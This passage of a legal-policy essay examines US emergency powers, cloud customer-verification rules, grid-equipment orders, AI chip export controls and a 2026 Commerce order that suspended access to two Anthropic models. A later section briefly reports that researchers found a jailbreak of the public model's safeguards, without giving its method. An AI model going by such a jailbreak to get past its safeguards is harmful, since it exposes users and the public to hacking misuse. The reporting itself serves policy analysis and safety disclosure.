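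Both judges rejected the government's argument that it was regulating contracts between businesses and leaving the videos alone. Without app stores and servers, users could not send videos across the border, and Congress had ruled out both direct and indirect bans. Beetlestone compared the videos to the films, photographs and artworks in the statute's list. Both rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew Trump's order in June 2021 before an appeals court could decide the question. In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok that did not depend on IEEPA, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

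Beetlestone's ruling also weakens the ban on renting compute, which otherwise looked legally secure. If a foreign newspaper rents American servers to publish its articles, an order cutting it off restricts the flow of information much as the hosting ban did. A foreign laboratory that rents chips for a training run has a weaker argument, because it is using the chips to build something and has not yet published anything.

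Lawyers would have to argue separately about a model's answers and the weights that produce them. The answers are mostly text, images and computer code, which the developer sends abroad whenever a foreign user asks a question. They look very much like information, and nothing in the exemption requires a human author. Closing foreign accounts would block the answers from crossing the border, just as the TikTok ban would have blocked the videos.

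The government's best reply is to cite a Treasury rule that the exemption covers only material that already exists when the parties make their deal. A model writes its answers after the customer has signed up, so on this view the developer is selling a service. A federal appeals court accepted this rule in 2011 when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold specialised software to Iranian buyers. The precedent is close to the AI case but may not last, because the court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. The reply is also weaker when a model only answers a foreign customer's questions than when an AI agent runs the customer's computers, because in the second case the customer is plainly paying for work.

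Weights are harder to classify. A developer could say that they are information, since they are a long file of numbers, and that Congress protected information "regardless of format or medium". The government would answer that people don't read weights but copy them onto a machine to run them. That makes them more like software, and Treasury rules already deny the exemption to exports of software that falls under American export regulations. The government could also interpret "informational materials" by the words around it, as the majority did with "regulate" in the tariff case. Those words mostly describe things that people read, watch or listen to. But they also include CD-ROMs, which weakens the government's argument because software was commonly sold on them in 1994.

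The exemption probably protects a chatbot's ordinary answers but not the model's weights, though no court has ruled on either. If so, a President would have firmer authority to stop a developer from sending its weights abroad than to make it close foreign users' accounts.

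## Declared emergencies over cloud computing and power equipment

Presidents have declared two national emergencies under IEEPA that already affect AI. One concerns foreign hackers, and officials stretched it to cover the rental of American computing power. The other concerns foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid that data centres depend on.

### How an emergency over hackers came to cover AI training

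On 1 April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over computer attacks from abroad in Executive Order 13694, and used it to freeze the attackers' property. President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) explained in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that this order took further action under Obama's emergency and did not declare a new one. Foreign hackers were renting servers from American cloud companies, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. So Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and let the department bar some of those customers.

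President Biden extended the use of the 2015 declaration to AI on 30 October 2023. Part of his Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking. Obama had used the declaration to freeze hackers' assets and Trump had used it to identify cloud customers, and neither Trump nor Biden had to declare a new emergency.

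### What cloud companies would have had to do

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity before opening an account. If the customer was a company, the checks would also have covered any individual who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Cloud companies would not have had to verify Americans' identities, but they would have had to ask every customer enough questions to tell who was American.

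The cloud company would also have had to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of the deal, or of learning about the run. The report would have given the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer would protect the weights. The draft's definition of "knowledge" included deliberately avoiding the facts, so a company could not have escaped the requirement by choosing not to find out. An American company that trained a model for a foreign client would have had to report it too. A cloud company that invested in a foreign AI developer by giving it computing credits would also have had to report, if it had reason to expect a large training run.

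Training runs did not need Commerce's approval, so reporting a run would not have stopped it. The draft did let the Secretary of Commerce ban service to a foreign customer with a pattern of using American servers for hacking, or to every customer in a country where a significant number of people did so. She could not ban service to a foreign laboratory merely because it was training a dangerous model. In that case, the department could only recommend precautions to the cloud company or review the deal under a separate power over technology transactions.

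The ban would also have been slow to take effect. The draft's preamble gave cloud companies 30 days after publication of the Secretary's decision, but the text of the rule gave them at least 180. On the longer timetable, a foreign developer could start a 116-day training run on the day of the decision and finish at least 64 days before the deadline.

A cloud company that broke the rule risked a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a foreign developer rented the data centre in Texas for the whole run, at $4.8 million a day, the rent would be about $557 million and the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion. The developer could avoid the rule by renting from an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary, because the bureau had left such subsidiaries out of the rule.

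The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the rule's identity checks costly and ineffective against large-scale abuse, and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Some companies warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Both objections are plausible, though a hacker who needs a few servers can hide behind a false name far more easily than a customer who needs 100,000 chips for four months. The reporting duty may therefore have been the more useful half of the rule, even though the emergency was about hacking.

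The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. A draft House bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order Commerce to require similar checks, which suggests that no such rule was in force by then. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn its proposal. The reporting duty lost its basis on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. Trump left his own 2021 order on customer checks in place.

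### Is foreign AI training part of the hacking threat?

An IEEPA order must deal with the declared threat, so a challenger would argue that AI training is a new threat and needs its own declaration. Obama declared his emergency over people who break into computers, which does not describe a French carmaker that rents American chips to train an engine-design model.

The rule's limit to models that could help hackers, which the government would cite in its defense, is weaker than it sounds. The draft's list of harmful uses included disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or other access), and any model that writes fluent prose can help with both. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. The bureau put off setting the technical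 threshold, so a judge could not have told from the draft whether the carmaker was included.

The reporting duty would probably have survived anyway. Commerce would have been collecting information about tools that hackers might use, which is much more closely linked to the declared threat than the drug-trafficking tariffs were, and reporting places little burden on innocent customers. A ban on all large training runs by foreigners would be harder to defend, since most of the customers it stopped would have no link to hacking. If officials imposed the ban because they feared that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the President would need to declare a separate emergency, because the existing one concerns hacking.

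A challenger could also argue that a threat is no longer "unusual and extraordinary" after more than a decade. That is a fair reading of the words' ordinary meaning, but judges rarely question a declaration.

An old emergency is attractive to a President because it has already been declared. As long as presidents keep renewing the 2015 emergency, any of them could restore the training reports with a new order, without identifying a new threat. Congress and the public would get less warning than from a new declaration about AI. The annual renewal notice would still be about hacking, even if monitoring AI training had become the most important measure under it.

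### The 2026 order on power equipment

Trump could not reuse his 2020 emergency over foreign-made grid equipment because the Biden administration had let it lapse. He had declared it in May of that year, and seven months later the Energy Department banned certain Chinese-made equipment that served critical defence facilities. The Biden administration revoked the ban in April 2021, before the emergency ended, according to National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment*.

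Trump declared a new emergency on 26 August 2026 over the foreign supply of grid equipment, which might contain hidden remote controls or stop arriving in a trade dispute. The Federal Register published the order as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) and numbers it 14421, although some lawyers call it 14420. The bulk power system consists of the high-voltage network and the power stations that keep it reliable. The order treats AI as something to protect. Trump gave the growth of data centres and AI as one reason why the country now depends more heavily on electricity and would suffer more from an attack.

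The Energy Secretary may prohibit a purchase, import, transfer or installation if all of these conditions hold:

- The equipment comes from outside the United States and is of a listed type, such as large transformers, circuit breakers, grid batteries or inverters (devices that convert the output of solar panels and batteries for the grid).
- A foreign country or national has an interest in the property, for which a supply contract is enough.
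- The transaction began after 26 August 2026.
- The equipment, or a critical component or service that goes with it, has a link to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to another government or company that the Secretary judges harmful to American security.
- The Secretary determines that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or catastrophic damage, or some other unacceptable risk to security.

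This could unintentionally delay a data centre. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 100,000 chips in Texas need 150 megawatts. A utility would normally deliver that much power through a high-voltage line and a substation. The order excludes local distribution, but upgrades to high-voltage equipment for large customers may fall under it, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*. If the utility had ordered its transformers from a Chinese factory and the Secretary banned the purchase, the utility would have to find another supplier before it could power the chips. Every 30 days of delay would cost the cloud company $144 million in lost rent.

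The order also lists backup generators and the battery systems that keep equipment running during a power cut, and data centres have plenty of both. However, the definition covers items used in the grid's substations, control rooms and power stations, so a data centre's own generator is probably outside it.

Uncertainty could slow projects before the department bans anything. Trump gave it 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish whatever rules it needed. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) reports that on 9 September the department asked for comments on questions such as how to apply the term "foreign-produced". *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that manufacturers wanted more clarity about software, whose country of origin can be hard to establish. Mondaq warns that the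 department may be able to undo a new deal before it has written any rules, so a utility that bought a transformer in September could not be sure of keeping it. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers and lenders to settle in their contracts who bears the cost of delay and replacement.

The Secretary may also require a utility to disconnect or remove equipment it installed before the order, after considering reliability and the supply of replacements. This is the legally weakest part of the order. According to National Law Review, it is unresolved whether IEEPA covers equipment that an American utility owns outright. There may be no remaining Chinese interest in a Chinese-made transformer that the utility paid for and installed years ago.

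For new purchases, the measure fits the emergency much better than the cloud rule did, because the Secretary may ban the same equipment that Trump declared a threat. The close fit also makes the order hard to use against AI. An official who wanted to slow the Texas data centre would have to find that its transformers had a prohibited foreign link and posed a risk. She could attach conditions to her approval, but only to reduce the concerns identified in the order, so she could not demand a smaller training run. She might hide her real motive behind a finding about sabotage, which a judge would struggle to detect.

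### An American developer with no foreign partner

| Who trains the model | Cloud rule as proposed | Power equipment order |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer renting chips in Texas from an American cloud company | Identity check and report; a ban only after a finding about hacking | Only if the grid equipment meets the conditions |
| A foreign developer renting chips abroad from an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary | Not covered | Not covered |
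| An American company in Texas training a model for a foreign client | Report | Only if the grid equipment meets the conditions |
| An American developer in Texas with no foreign owner, client or supplier | Not covered | Not covered |

The developer in the last row falls outside the cloud rule because the rule exempts accounts whose customers and main owners are all American. If the developer owned its chips, it would have no cloud account for the rule to cover. Commerce could not extend the rule to this developer by deleting the word "foreign" from its draft, because IEEPA's own foreign conditions would still apply.

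The power order does not depend on who uses the electricity or what for. If the utility buys American transformers, the Energy Secretary has nothing to prohibit, however dangerous the model they power. Suppose that on day 60 officials learn that the half-trained model is breaking into outside computers. Commerce would have received no report about the run, because the developer is American, and the Energy Secretary could not use the order to cut the power, because the transformers are American too.

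## AI chips: how export controls moved from emergency power to permanent law

Presidents also used declared emergencies to keep ordinary export controls in force. Those controls rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which expired in August 1994. Congress revived it in late 2000, and it expired again the following August. Each time it expired, the President declared an emergency under IEEPA and told officials to keep applying the old rules. Presidents renewed the declaration with a notice every year, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. By the Congressional Research Service's count, IEEPA supported the rules for nearly a quarter of a century.

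President George W. Bush's order of August 2001 identified the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology after the Export Administration Act expired. The emergency was therefore that Congress hadn't renewed a law, which is hard to reconcile with IEEPA's requirement of an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Courts still upheld convictions under the export rules. The penalties were also weak, since until 2006 the maximum civil fine under IEEPA was about $11,000 per violation, less than the price of one of today's leading AI chips.

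Congress replaced this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. The Act gave the export rules permanent authority, according to Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the "Gaps" on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018). It also set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency anyway, mainly for a few provisions that the Act had not replaced, and President Biden did so as late as August 2024.

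### What officials must consider, and who can check

The 2018 Act requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy before using export controls, and to use them only as far as necessary. They must keep assessing whether the controls damage American leadership in science and manufacturing. The Act also states that controls imposed by one country are generally less effective than controls agreed with others. Officials must refuse a licence if the export would significantly harm the industries that supply the American military.

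A company can do little if officials skip these steps. The Act exempts their decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires an agency to publish a draft rule, take comments and defend its reasons in court. The Commerce Department can therefore put a chip rule into force the day it is published and ask for comments afterwards, as it did on 19 November 2026.

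A company may still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the department's powers. A Chinese clothing maker made the second argument after the department blacklisted it over forced labour. A federal appeals court considered the argument in 2022 and refused to suspend the listing.

### How a sale comes to need a licence

| Form of control | What makes a licence necessary | Example |
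|---|---|---|
| Control list | The product fits a technical description | A chip above a performance threshold |
| End use | The exporter knows, or has reason to know, of a restricted use | Building missiles or chemical weapons |
| End user | The buyer is on a list | Chinese AI chip companies added in December 2022 |
| "Is informed" letter | The department tells one company that it needs a licence | Nvidia in 2022 and 2025 |

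The control list has more than 3,000 entries. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the threshold for the strictest category as 4,800. Less powerful chips can also need a licence if their performance is high relative to their area.

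A company that needs a licence applies to the Commerce Department, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Commerce's rules set how officials approach each kind of application. Some face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while others are reviewed case by case without that presumption. Commerce can close or reopen a market by changing which approach applies, without changing the list.

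Many controls apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that its goods are headed for a restricted use. In an "is informed" letter, the department tells a company that a product carries an unacceptable risk of such a use. The company can then no longer claim it didn't know, and any further shipment of the product without a licence breaks the law. The department need not publish the letter, and rivals can keep selling similar products until they get letters of their own. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the department can also send one to an individual.

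### The two letters to Nvidia

The letter of 26 August 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 chip and its forthcoming H100. The department said that military users in China or Russia might obtain them. Nvidia made the letter public five days later, when it told investors that the requirement put about $400 million of expected Chinese sales at risk that quarter. AMD, a rival chip designer, received a letter too. The letters stopped the sales while officials finished rules for every exporter, which the department published on 7 October.

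The 2025 letter concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay just under the limits on the control list. The 2023 list covered chips scoring 2,400 or more that also met a minimum density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). It could also cover chips scoring at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more. The H20 scored about 2,370 and had a density of about 2.9, so it met neither test.

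On 9 April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China anyway, because buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Five days later the department said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion. It also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

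In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant the licences. The Act did not require anyone to show that the risk had fallen since April. Such letters let officials act quickly when they discover a danger, but the same power let them impose a multibillion-dollar loss on one company and reverse the decision three months later. In June 2026 the department wrote to the AI developer Anthropic about access to its models.

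### From near-total refusal to licensed sales

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes the rules as unusual because the United States acted alone, against one country, and restricted essentially commercial products. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. That aim is much broader than keeping parts out of a particular weapon. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

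Biden's officials went further in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into tiers and would have required licences for chip exports almost everywhere. It also put the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department did not formally withdraw most of it until 19 November 2026. Until then, companies did not know which parts still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

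In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

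Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, from records released by a House committee, that US officials approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips in all. More than 30% were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, although officials had approved some of the licences before the Pentagon listed the buyer. Officials didn't approve everything, since Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, asked for roughly 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

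China then kept most of the chips out. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "minimal exports" of H200s had gone to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August Beijing was admitting some under its own import licences, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that buyers had to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why. About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong at the time. In the quarter ending in October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers.

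### Paying for permission

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, and the Commerce Department began issuing licences.

Critics had two strong legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids the department to charge a fee for processing or considering a licence application. A company that cannot sell without a licence has little choice about paying, which weakens any defence that the companies had agreed to the payments. The agreement was hard to challenge in court because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation putting the arrangement into effect.

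For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25% and collected it as a tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government charges the tariff. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) says the deal required this route so that the government could collect it. The tariff rests on a 1962 trade law about imports that threaten national security, so the Supreme Court's ruling against IEEPA tariffs does not settle whether this tariff is lawful.

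An import tariff is much easier to defend legally than a share of export revenue. But the White House exempted chips imported for American data centres, so the tariff falls largely on chips that will soon be re-exported, and a court could treat it as an export tax despite its name. Whatever a court decided, the payments also weaken the security argument for the controls, because giving the Treasury a quarter of a chip's price does not make the chip less dangerous in a Chinese buyer's hands.

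### Chips at home and chips for rent

Because the Texas developer's chips never left the country, export controls cannot cap its training run, though they can hold back its foreign rivals.

Foreign customers can also rent chips without importing them. The October 2023 rules required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if they were shipped to a third country. Many companies thought this did not cover a data centre in Malaysia that owned the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

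The November 2026 rule restricts this business by controlling chip sales. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that pool their machines count as one. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the department presumes the seller knows that a licence is needed. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, so a Chinese video company can still rent chips to rank its videos.

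By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H200s cross the threshold. If each sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, like the chips in Texas, 757 of them would take about 42 years to finish the 10²⁷-FLOP training run. A single site below the threshold therefore has enough chips for ordinary business computing but too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies headquartered in the United States.

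The department also claimed that renting had been restricted since 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the older control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to Chinese companies themselves. On this reading, a supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. The department told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

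Morrison Foerster calls the department's assertions contestable, and they look weak when applied to past sales. The 2023 wording did not mention renting, and in 2025 officials announced that they would not enforce restrictions that would have limited it. A company facing a fine could argue that the Constitution entitles it to fair warning of what the law forbids, and the exemption from ordinary court review does not remove that defence.

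The new rule still does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. The chip rules would not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting the Texas data centre, and the stalled cloud rule of 2024 would only have required a report.

Congress has considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would require foreigners to have a licence before using controlled chips over a network (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The vote suggests that many legislators doubted whether the 2018 Act already covered renting.

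A second attempt was closer to becoming law in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. It would also ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Another bill would make the department require tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill by 4 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

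### What Congress gave up with the declaration

The permanent law gave the chip controls a much stronger legal basis. They do not depend on IEEPA, so an exporter cannot challenge them by arguing that a threat from China is no longer "unusual and extraordinary". Officials also don't have to find a foreign owner or contract before acting, because the export itself gives them authority over the sale.

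But the Act never requires a President to publicly declare that something has changed. Its purposes include foreign policy and American competitiveness, so it allows for both Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead and Trump's decision to sell H200s. Officials closed the Chinese market in 2022 and partly reopened it in 2025 without declaring that a danger had begun or ended.

The old declarations were a poor safeguard because the annual notices concerned an expired statute and gave Congress no information about which goods officials were blocking. Congress now gets better information under a law of August 2025. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act* (2025) describes the law, which requires yearly reports on licence applications and enforcement involving blacklisted companies in countries under an American arms embargo. But the reports can arrive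 months after the chips have left. To reverse a licensing policy, Congress has to pass a new law, which the President may veto, because it cannot end the policy by declining to renew it.

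## Model access: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against a finished AI model, the first known case of its kind. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of such models voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

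1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified testing process, which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

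Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Trump cited the Constitution and the laws in general as his authority, but no specific statute. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that description and presents the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. It also raises the concern that the scheme may be too weak, because developers can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

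The legal scholar J. Benton Heath saw the opposite danger, that the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely without publishing a rule for anyone to comment on or challenge. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 8 June 2026), he pointed out that the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The NSA could designate a model by a secret test, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners' early access may last and no criteria for choosing them. Heath accepted that the arrangement would work only if developers cooperated, but he expected the largest ones to do so because it could protect them from smaller rivals.

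Heath reads the 30-day clause correctly, but the order gives officials no way to stop a developer that wants to release its model anyway. Section 3(c) protects developers less than it seems to, because the order does not forbid licensing under other laws and section 5 leaves every department's existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's licensing power.

Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could see the framework, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's case depends mainly on what the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic in June, because secrecy alone does not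 turn a voluntary scheme into a licence.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of approved organisations for defending computer systems. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

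Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

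Anthropic turned both models off for every customer and announced it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

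In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to block access by foreign nationals.

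Anthropic's account of the settlement includes no measure that keeps foreigners out. The new classifier applies equally to users in Ohio and Beijing. Officials had restricted the model because of who might use it, but they lifted the restriction after the company changed how the model responds to all users. That strongly suggests that the main concern was a safety flaw and that nationality mattered mostly because export law requires it.

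### A finding in place of an emergency

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without a declared emergency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited. One is a Commerce rule that lets the department send an "is informed" letter if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging technology power.

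The trigger was therefore an official finding about a fairly narrow danger, but Lutnick's order went much further. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, and then required a licence for every foreigner, so even a Danish nurse lost access. The letter did not restrict Americans, which weakens the possible defence that a Russian spy might pose as a Dane, since he could also pose as an American.

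On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked about the findings (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence risk, who had tested the model, whether rival models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before officials name an emerging technology.

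Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licences (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right for a letter about military intelligence, but it does not explain how the department could also rely on section 4817 without the steps that the four members say it requires.

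The public evidence was thin and contradictory. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally. When Anthropic tested the reported results, several less capable models found the same software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a far worse problem, a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The department has not published a test result that would show which account is correct.

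Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such evaluations. Anthropic says researchers there tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, the letter is harder to justify, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

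Anthropic had few ways to contest the finding. It could apply for a licence, but the department that had imposed the restriction would decide the application. The 2018 Act left only narrow grounds for suing. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and it had good reasons to want a quick settlement because it had confidentially filed to go public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. The restrictions ended sooner than Anthropic could have expected from a full court case, but the department also avoided a ruling on whether it can impose them again.

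### Is using a model an export?

Export law gives the department authority over a transaction only if something is exported, but customers used Fable and Mythos over the internet while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the department's authority as plausible but uncertain, and distinguishes three things the department might be trying to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

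Export control law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy to Berlin is an export, and giving one to a German engineer in San Francisco is probably a "deemed export", which the rules treat as a shipment to her home country. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to the weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

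A model's answer might also count as technology under the export rules, which define it as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for building such an item could qualify, but most of what people ask a chatbot is nothing like that. The Harvard Law Review essay also points out that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

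Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law. If the user is a foreigner inside the United States, the department must show a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. If the user is abroad, the department must show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, even though the model never moved.

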